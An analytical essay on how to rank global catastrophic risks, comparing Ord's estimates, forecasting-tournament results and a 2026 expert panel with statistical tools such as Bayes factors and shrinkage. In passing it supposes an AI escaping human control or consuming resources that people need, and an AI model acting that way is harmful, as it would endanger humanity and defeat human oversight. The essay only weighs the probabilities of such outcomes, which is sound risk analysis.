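They considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies, and reduced human capability (what people are able to do and be). For deaths, the scale runs from millions or fewer to billions or more within a few years. For the other three, they looked at how severe the damage would be, how far it would spread, and whether it would last months, decades or centuries. They also described the quality of the evidence.

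Willis and colleagues gave frequencies for eruptions and asteroid impacts but declined to compare all six hazards by probability, partly because they lacked evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and the known ones happened long ago, and rapid and extreme climate change would come from processes that scientists understand poorly. The team doubted that careful polling of experts would fill such gaps, and expected to have low confidence in probabilities from any source "for the foreseeable future". They call this deep uncertainty, in which any probability is at best imprecise. For example, published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%.

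Their other reason would apply even if they had the numbers. People usually multiply probability by consequence to compare unlike risks on one scale. But asteroid estimates come from craters and telescopes, while AI estimates come largely from arguments about systems nobody has built yet. The team wrote that setting the two side by side would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

Instead, they described how each catastrophe could unfold, in what some researchers call a storyline. Readers can see from it which steps are well understood and where someone could intervene, and officials can test their plans against it.

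Placed beside Ord's estimates, the team's remarks on evidence show an awkward pattern.

| Threat | Evidence, according to Willis and colleagues | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Little data and little rigorous modelling | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | Little evidence on deliberate or accidental release | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable | 1 in 1,000 |
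| Climate change | Good near-term temperature forecasts, more doubt about later decades and tipping points | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | Clear evidence that they erupt, limited knowledge of when and of the global effects | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | A geological record and direct observation | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ord's ranking runs roughly from the risks with the weakest evidence to those with the strongest. This suggests that new evidence could move the estimates at the top furthest. It doesn't show that his top two estimates are too high. Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence is not the same as low probability, and means only that the current understanding could easily change.

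Their case against comparison has a practical difficulty, because a government with a fixed budget has to divide it, and any division reflects some view of how the risks compare. If officials never write that view down, nobody can check it. Rough estimates with wide ranges, such as Ord's, which allow for a factor of three either way, at least give critics something to dispute.

Willis and colleagues offer a partial answer by matching the kind of action to the quality of the evidence. They say governments should draw up plans where the evidence is good enough and fund research first where it is poor. This helps an official who is already responsible for one hazard much more than it helps someone deciding how to divide resources among hazards.

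The team did make one broad comparison, of how the risks would change over the next decade. They expect the risk from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets to stay level or fall, and the risk from the other four to rise. They could not say how large the rise would be for AI. This fits the usual division between natural hazards and dangers that people create or make worse.

### How independent were the reviewers?

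Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and Ord each returned to an order they already held, and each kept the same threat in first place. These shouldn't count as three independent confirmations, because all three had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Berger acknowledged in 2014 that most of the people he could find who compared catastrophic risks had connections to the movement, and that his organisation had strong ties to it. He consulted Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord also worked. Open Philanthropy helped fund that institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' blog series *Averting Global Catastrophe*. Ord gave his 2024 update at an effective altruism conference, and 80,000 Hours listed building the movement as a pressing problem until 2025.

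People who know one another may agree because they are right or because they share a mistake, for instance about how much weight future generations deserve or how easily civilisation would recover. A shared mistake would appear in all three rankings, so their agreement is probably worth more than one opinion but much less than three independent ones. The EPA's staff and RAND's team worked for the US government and had different starting points. Neither produced the usual order, although the EPA's staff were ranking different problems and RAND's team chose not to rank at all.

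Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours also ranked the risks by something other than severity. Berger set nuclear weapons aside because other donors were already paying for the work, so his list doesn't show that they matter less than geoengineering. That reason has since weakened, because the MacArthur Foundation, which Ord says supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, has withdrawn from the field. By Berger's criteria, nuclear work should now look more attractive than it did in 2014, even if the danger of nuclear war had stayed the same.

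Organisations also have reasons to keep a ranking once they have acted on it. By 2015 Open Philanthropy was trying to hire a full-time biosecurity specialist, and 80,000 Hours has spent years advising people to build careers around AI. Morgenstern saw the same tendency at the EPA. An established programme acquires staff who support it and data that justify spending more on it, while it is harder to argue for spending on a newly discovered problem because the data are poor.

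Ord's revision is therefore the only one of the five that checks an earlier ranking of the gravest threats by how dangerous they are, and Ord was checking his own ranking.

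## How strong must new evidence be to change the order?

Ord estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. The pandemic estimate would have to triple to match the one for AI. The nuclear war estimate would have to rise a hundredfold, which would take much stronger evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives exactly how strong the evidence must be in each case.

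### Updating with Bayes factors

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, state the rule as:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

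Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose a reviewer learns that several laboratories have lost track of dangerous modified pathogens. She puts the chance of learning this at 60% if an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and at 20% if it won't. The Bayes factor is therefore 3. Her prior odds of 1 to 29 become 3 to 29, a probability of 9.4%, just below AI's 10%.

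| Change in the estimate | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 to 1 in 10 (pandemics reach AI) | 1 to 29 | 1 to 9 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 30 (nuclear war reaches pandemics) | 1 to 999 | 1 to 29 | 34 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 (nuclear war reaches AI) | 1 to 999 | 1 to 9 | 111 |

Kass and Raftery give a rough scale for such numbers, adapted from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. They call a factor above 100 "decisive" and one between 10 and 100 "strong", and they consider anything below 3.2 worth no more than a bare mention. Evidence in that lowest category could still bring engineered pandemics level with AI. The labels don't account for what is at stake, and Kass and Raftery note that the right standard depends on the context. They cite an argument that a court should convict on forensic evidence alone only if it brings the odds of guilt to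 at least 1,000 to 1.

Several weak findings can together be strong evidence, because the Bayes factors of independent findings multiply. Five independent findings with a factor of 3 each would be more than enough to bring nuclear war level with AI. Five reports that rely on the same climate model are not independent, so together they are closer to one finding than to five.

A reviewer also can't expect to find strong evidence very often. Suppose she puts nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 but thinks there is a 5% chance that her review will raise the figure to 1 in 10. Then her estimate should already be at least 5% × 1/10, or 1 in 200. If she keeps it at 1 in 1,000, she can expect such a rise with a probability of at most 1%. If her estimate were 1 in 30, the probability of a rise to 1 in 10 could be as high as 1 in 3.

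Evidence about only one step in an argument can also move the final estimate only so far. For example, Ord multiplies a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. If researchers proved that every full-scale war would do so, his estimate would rise to 5%, half of his estimate for AI. If full-scale war became certain but the 2% didn't change, the estimate would be 2%, below his estimate for engineered pandemics. Nuclear war can rank first only if both numbers rise or the estimate for AI falls.

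### The chance that a review swaps two threats

A simple model gives the chance that a review reverses the order of two threats. Suppose the review shifts each estimate by a random number of orders of magnitude, drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s.

If one estimate starts at r times the other, the gap between them is log10(r) orders of magnitude. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with a standard deviation of s√2. The threats change places if that difference is larger than the gap and in the right direction, which has a probability of:

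Φ(−log10(r) / (s√2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The starting estimate for AI is three times the one for engineered pandemics, a gap of 0.48 orders of magnitude. With s = 0.5, the formula gives Φ(−0.67), or about 25%.

| Pair | Ratio on Ord's figures | Chance of a swap, s = 0.5 | Chance of a swap, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and engineered pandemics | 3 | 25% | 37% |
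| Engineered pandemics and nuclear war | 33 | 1.6% | 14% |
| AI and nuclear war | 100 | 0.2% | 8% |

Nuclear war and climate change start level, so either is equally likely to come out ahead, whatever the value of s.

Ord's margin of error, a factor of three either way, suggests that s is about 0.5. As a reader commented on Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, so Ord is in effect claiming to have the right power of ten. If he meant a 90% range, s would be only about 0.3 and the chance of a swap at the top would fall to 12%. Aird's doubts about Ord's precision suggest that s is 1 or more.

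However, s measures how far a review would move an estimate, which can be much less than how wrong the estimate is. If nobody can gather useful evidence about a threat, a review may hardly change its estimate even if the estimate is badly wrong. Ord reviewed his own estimates after four years and left all of his rounded figures unchanged.

With s = 1, the model would raise AI from 10% to more than 100% about one time in six. Using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, avoids this because even very large odds correspond to a probability below 100%. For example, a tenfold increase in the odds raises AI from 10% to 53%. The change of scale makes little difference for Ord's figures. On the new scale, the chance that AI and pandemics change order is 24% with s = 0.5 and 36% with s = 1, and for AI and nuclear war it is 0.2% and 7%. The change would matter much more for someone who started with AI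 at 50%.

Shared errors matter more. A reviewer who is too pessimistic about whether civilisation could recover from a collapse may overestimate several threats at once, and correcting that mistake would lower them together and leave most of the order intact. If two errors each have standard deviation s and their correlation is ρ, their difference has standard deviation s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that nuclear war overtakes AI falls from 8% to about 2%. Errors can also move two estimates in opposite directions. If a reviewer moves pathogens designed with the help of AI from the AI category to pandemics, one estimate rises and the other falls, which makes a swap more likely.

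### Why the top estimate is probably too high

When someone estimates many risks and ranks them, the highest estimate is probably too high, because a threat is more likely to come first if an error raised its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two researchers in decision analysis, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, it would average about 2.

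The optimizer's curse remains even when one option really is best. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which fixed a simulation error in their original figures, covers the case where the options' true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbouring options equals the standard deviation of the estimation errors, a person who picks the highest estimate chooses the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates its value by 0.54 standard deviations on average across all choices. If the errors had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, that would be an overestimate by a factor of about 3.5.

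The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is that people expect too much of what they choose, not that they choose badly. This is a fair account when all the estimates are equally reliable, because correcting them doesn't change their order. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the order itself can be wrong. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example from Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected from their share of all schools. A few unusually strong or weak pupils can shift a small school's average a lot, so small schools are overrepresented at both the top and bottom of the rankings. A threat about which there is very little evidence may reach the top of a list of risks in the same way.

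In June 2026 the blogger titotal applied this reasoning to existential risks in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The post simulates a researcher who ranks 100 threats. Most of the true risks are close to 1 in 10 million, larger risks are increasingly rare, and the researcher's errors have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In the typical run, the highest estimate is more than 50,000 times too high.

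That number depends heavily on what titotal assumed. One commenter objected that the true risks in the simulation covered only about two orders of magnitude while the estimates covered far more, so errors were bound to decide the ranking. Titotal replied with a run that used more varied true risks and smaller errors, and the typical overestimate was still over a hundredfold. Another commenter pointed out that the simulation leaves almost no room for a threat that really is likely, and that its simulated researcher never learns from evidence. The direction of the effect is well established, but the simulation can't show how far to reduce the estimate for AI.

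The same commenter argued that several people had independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone ranked it against other threats, so its high rank wasn't simply a result of noise in the estimates. Titotal answers that people are asked about AI, and not about supervolcanoes, because earlier rankings put AI high. Both may be partly right, and a reviewer could learn more by checking where each estimate came from.

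### A worked example

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the typical value for its reference class, the group of things it is compared with. Shrinkage moves less reliable estimates further.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risks from all hazards centre on 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A reviewer estimates AI at 10^−1, with an error of 1.5 orders, and nuclear war at 10^−3, with an error of 0.5. The share of an estimate's distance from the centre that she should keep is:

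spread² / (spread² + error²)

For AI this is 1 / (1 + 2.25), or 31%. Her estimate is three orders of magnitude above the centre, so she keeps 0.9 of those three orders and ends at 10^−3.1. For nuclear war it is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. Her estimate there is one order above the centre, so she keeps 0.8 of that order and ends at 10^−3.2.

| Threat | First estimate | Share kept | Median after shrinkage | Mean after shrinkage | Chance that the risk exceeds 1 in 100 |
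|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 31% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 190 | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 930 | 0.4% |

AI's hundredfold lead over nuclear war has almost disappeared from the medians, the values that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. But AI's mean is still about five times nuclear war's. The reviewer is still much less certain about AI, with a remaining standard deviation (σ) of 0.83 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.45 for nuclear war. Greater uncertainty on this scale raises the mean relative to the median, because the high possibilities add more to the average than the low ones take away. The mean equals the median multiplied by 10^(1.15σ²).

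The reviewer should use the mean to compare how likely the threats are. A hazard with a 10% chance of carrying a 1 in 10 risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance of being harmless, has a median risk of zero but a mean risk of 1 in 100. A reviewer who used the median would wrongly ignore it. Ranked by the mean, AI stays ahead of nuclear war in the example, even after a severe correction.

The mean also has a weakness, because it depends on the least certain part of the estimate. Nearly three-quarters of AI's mean comes from the 10% of possibilities in which its risk exceeds 1 in 100. With these assumptions, a hazard the reviewer knew nothing about would have a mean of about 1 in 700, higher than nuclear war's. Ranking by means can therefore place a hazard higher simply because less is known about it, so a reviewer should publish both figures. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments,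 likewise finds that the best correction for a selected winner depends on the decision-maker's goal.

Ord's 1 in 10 is his overall judgement, so it may already include some of this caution. If it does, shrinking it again would count the same doubt twice. Titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks make an explicit correction, but acknowledged that some may lower their figures out of modesty.

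### Should all hazards share one reference class?

The example treats AI and nuclear war as part of one family of hazards whose risks centre on 1 in 10,000. Nobody has observed the true risks of such hazards, so that figure is a judgement, and other reasonable judgements give different results.

| Assumption | AI, median | Nuclear war, median |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 1,600 |
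| Hazards vary by two orders instead of one | 1 in 120 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Hazards centre on 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The error for AI is one order instead of 1.5 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 1,600 |
| The error for AI is two orders instead of 1.5 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,600 |

AI's median varies about twentyfold across these rows, while nuclear war's varies by less than a factor of two. The estimate for AI, which has the weakest evidence, depends most on the reference class. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) also warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior (what the analyst assumes before seeing the result), and arguably more so when the analyst has selected the winners. Their warning concerns online experiments at Meta, where analysts have far more data.

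Analysing unlike things together can hide credible findings and produce doubtful ones, as the statistician Bradley Efron showed with brain scans in *Simultaneous inference* (2008). The scans compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 points in the brain. When Efron analysed all the points together, 198 showed a significant difference, nine of them in the back half. When he analysed the halves separately, the front had 281 significant points and the back had none. In a *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on related work, he wrote that the right set to test together is not always the full set an investigator supplies.

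Natural hazards are the clearest case for a separate class, because we can infer little about the risks of new technologies from evidence that natural risks are low. Putting asteroids in the same class as AI would lower the estimate of AI risk for no good reason.

But a class of only new, human-made dangers has few members and no long track record. Efron could estimate what was typical for each half of the brain from thousands of points, but a reviewer of global threats has perhaps a dozen cases and only other people's estimates of them, which may share the errors she wants to correct. Jim Buhler, commenting on titotal's post, doubts there is a sensible prior for comparing work on existential risks with work in a field as different as global health. Without one, he says, the curse gives no reason to mark the estimates down.

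Stein's paradox, a 1955 result that Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, offers some support for shrinkage even when the class is arbitrary. With three or more quantities, shrinking the estimates towards a common point can lower the total expected error, even if the quantities are unrelated. The standard result assumes that the errors are unbiased and of known size, and nobody can say that of AI forecasts. It also concerns the total error across the list, so shrinkage can worsen the estimate for an unusual item. A reviewer who mainly wants to know whether AI belongs at the top therefore can't rely on this result.

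Using one reference class for all the threats is therefore hard to justify, but giving each threat its own class would mean no correction. It is more reasonable to try a few classes, such as all hazards, all human-made hazards and all new technologies, and see whether the order changes.

### What to write down before the review

A reviewer who reads new evidence before deciding what would count as strong can set the standard to suit the order she prefers. She should therefore record her estimates before reading it, stating the exact outcome and period each one covers, whether it is a median or a mean, and whether she has already shrunk it.

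Each estimate also needs a range, such as one she is 90% sure contains the figure she would give after a thorough review. She uses the ranges to set the values of s in the swap formula, which can differ between threats. The charity evaluator GiveWell describes a similar practice in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. For some models, its staff plan to calculate 25th and 75th percentiles as a reminder of how uncertain the main figure is, though they consider better inputs the best defence against the optimizer's curse.

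Each position on the list should also have a range. *csranks* (2024) describes a statistical tool for rankings and applies it to countries' scores in an international mathematics test. The United Kingdom's true rank could have been anywhere from 7th to 23rd at roughly 95% confidence, while Colombia's was almost certainly 37th. A list of global threats might similarly put asteroids firmly near the bottom and AI anywhere from first to third.

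The most useful entries are the findings that would force a swap. Ord's figures, broken into their parts, give a starting point.

| Swap | What would force it, with everything else unchanged |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics pass AI | The pandemic estimate rises above 10%, or the chance of losing control of an AI more intelligent than humanity falls from 20% to below 7% |
| Nuclear war passes engineered pandemics | The share of full-scale wars that end humanity's potential rises from 2% to above 67%; or that share rises to 20% and the chance of war exceeds 17% |
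| Nuclear war passes AI | The chance of full-scale war and the share that end humanity's potential both rise, for instance to more than 50% and 20% |
| Climate change passes nuclear war | Any rise in the climate estimate, since the two start level |

For each question she plans to study, the reviewer should also write down how probable each answer would be if the risk were high and if it were low. The ratio of those two probabilities is the answer's Bayes factor, and recording it in advance prevents her from adjusting it once she knows the answer. If she expects the review to raise an estimate on average, she should raise it before she starts.

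## What do experts and forecasters say when they judge the threats together?

Ord's estimates are one person's judgement, and the organisations that ranked the threats in a similar order had ties to the same movement. In a forecasting study, a larger and more varied group can answer the same questions. The largest such study of these threats so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

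### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 172 questions and 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar reverses these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI, so there must have been more than 80 of them.) Some experts specialised in one of the threats, while others studied existential risk in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams to discuss their forecasts. Williams explains that each team wrote an account of the best arguments for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the points on which its members still disagreed. The process had four stages, and participants could revise their forecasts as they went.

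Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose forecasts come true, but the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes. For questions about dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and scored well if those predictions were accurate. The organisers also awarded prizes for persuasive written reasons. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to take a question seriously, but it can't correct a mistake that the whole group shares.

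The tournament didn't treat all five threats alike. Its funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might generate dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about global catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, without debate or written reasons. They left climate change out of the catastrophe and extinction questions after climate experts advised them that its effects would be too slow to kill a tenth of humanity within five years and that the risk of extinction was extremely low. The main results don't have a separate figure for great-power war.

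### Which threat came first?

The table gives each group's median probability for the period to 2100. For the individual threats, "experts" means specialists in that threat: about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only seven for pathogens. The nuclear figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute, and those for pathogens are from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

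| Threat | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

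The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction, because they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their extinction figure for each threat by their catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of that likelihood, about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons.

The teams' written arguments help explain the difference. Many participants thought a nuclear war would fall mostly on the Northern Hemisphere and leave people alive in remote places. Killing even a tenth of humanity would take many weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, and participants disagreed about whether a nuclear winter would happen. Some argued similarly that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Others replied that it might use up resources everyone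 needs or make the environment uninhabitable, and that living somewhere remote would not protect people from either.

Nuclear weapons' lead over AI for catastrophe is small, and a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of an AI catastrophe would remove it. The superforecasters' later answers suggest that learning artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2070 might be enough. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that it would, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by then. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 1% on that assumption, compared with 0.225% without it. If the assumption raised their estimate for catastrophe by even half as large a factor, AI would rank first for both catastrophe and extinction.

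The specialists already ranked AI first on both. The two groups differed more about second place. Contrary to the usual order, nuclear weapons rank above engineered pathogens in three of the table's four columns. The exception is the specialists' extinction estimates, which put engineered pathogens at 1% and nuclear weapons at 0.55%.

That exception is weak evidence. The 1% comes from seven specialists in biological risk and the 0.55% from a different group of 13 nuclear specialists, so the comparison may reflect how worried each field is about its own subject. Experts in other fields gave nuclear extinction a median of 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear specialists' figure. Williams also writes that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction. The specialists' medians don't fit that claim, which is another reason not to use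 them to decide which risk ranks second.

Ord and the superforecasters disagree greatly about second place. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters think extinction from nuclear weapons is about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. Ord's figures run to 2120 and cover all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, so they aren't directly comparable with the superforecasters'. But the broader definition probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because it should also raise the figure for nuclear war, which could cause a collapse without recovery.

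The superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for the named threats add up to about 0.5%, half their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total, but many participants may also have expected a danger that wasn't on the list, as Ord did.

### Did the debate change anyone's mind?

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate, but it didn't. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

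Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of convergence puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, since four months of shared arguments should have brought them closer together. It makes more sense to them if people mostly looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

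Some participants blamed the format. The debate took place in written comments, mostly between strangers with anonymous usernames. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the question by then. A few experts meeting in person for a week might have done better. The tournament shows that this kind of debate doesn't settle the matter, but we don't know whether a better one would.

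The gap comes partly from disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive, but mostly from disagreement about what it would do. Among participants who answered the post-tournament survey, the AI experts' median tournament forecast for extinction from AI was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' figure. When both groups were asked in the survey to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, the experts' figure rose to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' 1%.

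Between the first survey and the last, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten, even though they hadn't debated the question directly. The biorisk specialists' median rose slightly, but 14 specialists answered the first survey and only seven answered the last, so the rise could simply reflect who was left.

### How accurate were the participants?

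By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The organisers compared these answers with participants' 2022 predictions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
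|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

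Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there is no evidence that it beat the rule that extends the trend.

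The organisers looked for a link between accuracy on the short-range questions and worry about 2100, and found none for any of the long-term risks. The experts were less surprised by AI progress, but this doesn't show that they are also closer to the truth about AI risk.

The AI results still matter for ranking the threats, because superforecasters who underestimated AI progress probably also underestimated the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. Correcting that would move their estimate of AI risk towards the higher one they gave on the assumption that it arrives. I would not infer more than that, because faster progress is weak evidence of whether the systems will be dangerous, and most of the disagreement is about that danger. But even a small rise would put AI level with nuclear weapons for risk of catastrophe, so the superforecasters' 2022 ranking on that measure is probably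 out of date.

### The 2026 panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a newer study by the same institute, describes a group of 339 experts who answer new questions about AI every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, using the tournament's definition of such a catastrophe.

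The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median forecasts under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
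| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The organisers also divided each expert's AI figure by that expert's figure for all causes. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

AI must rank first if it accounts for two-thirds of the risk, but if it accounts for 30%, another threat could be larger. The panel didn't divide the rest of the risk among the other threats, so we can't tell from its answers whether pandemics or nuclear war come second.

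The shares also depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share saw the other threats as large dangers in their own right. Two people could expect the same pandemic, started with the help of AI, and one could count it as an AI catastrophe while the other counted it as a pandemic.

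It is unclear how likely the rapid scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) was criticized for giving it a figure of 23%, which looked like a probability. The institute reworded the report to explain that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. Because this is a forecast of opinion, multiplying it by the 10% would not give a proper estimate of the risk.

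Experts don't seem to be more worried about AI after four years of fast progress than the tournament's experts were in 2022. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% without assuming rapid progress, while the 2026 panel gave 10% even assuming rapid progress. But these are different people, and the tournament recruited partly among those who study existential risk, so the choice of experts may matter as much as four years of evidence.

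Superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. Some panellists thought that disasters on this scale would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The institute's next round of questions, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about AI's benefits.

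The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks risks very differently because its survey measures perceived severity rather than the chance of mass death. More than 1,300 respondents rated how severe a range of risks would be over two and ten years. Over ten years, they put extreme weather first and harmful outcomes of AI fifth, with misinformation and biodiversity loss also near the top. A respondent could rate extreme weather as the most severe problem of the next decade and still think it almost certain not to kill 800 million people, so the survey doesn't contradict the forecasting studies.

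### Are these probabilities worth having?

Critics doubt that anyone can forecast such events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments have to prioritise, and that a 10% chance of extinction within decades would obviously justify making AI a top priority. But it argues that forecasts of this kind are too unreliable to guide that decision. RAND's team declined to rank the threats by probability for similar reasons.

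People learn to forecast well by finding out when they were wrong, but forecasters of catastrophic risks almost never get that feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded this in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, shortly before the tournament began. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) report in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that superforecasters' accuracy fell markedly on questions more than a year ahead.

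The tournament's participants had little to calibrate on, even for nuclear weapons, which have almost 80 years of history. Most counted no nuclear catastrophes, so they started from a rate of zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

The people who answer may also be unusual. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Selection can also work in the other direction. Beard and colleagues describe how the researcher David Manheim tried to question infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many rejected the idea at first. After he worked through what such a disease would need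 to be like, they gave useful answers and largely agreed, but they didn't want to be quoted because they feared for their reputations. A survey that relies on volunteers would probably miss such experts.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two formats also came with different examples. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but nobody had tested it on them. The tournament's background material on AI might also have influenced people, because it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Showing people earlier estimates for AI alone could change how the threats rank, whereas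 a format that inflated every answer equally would not.

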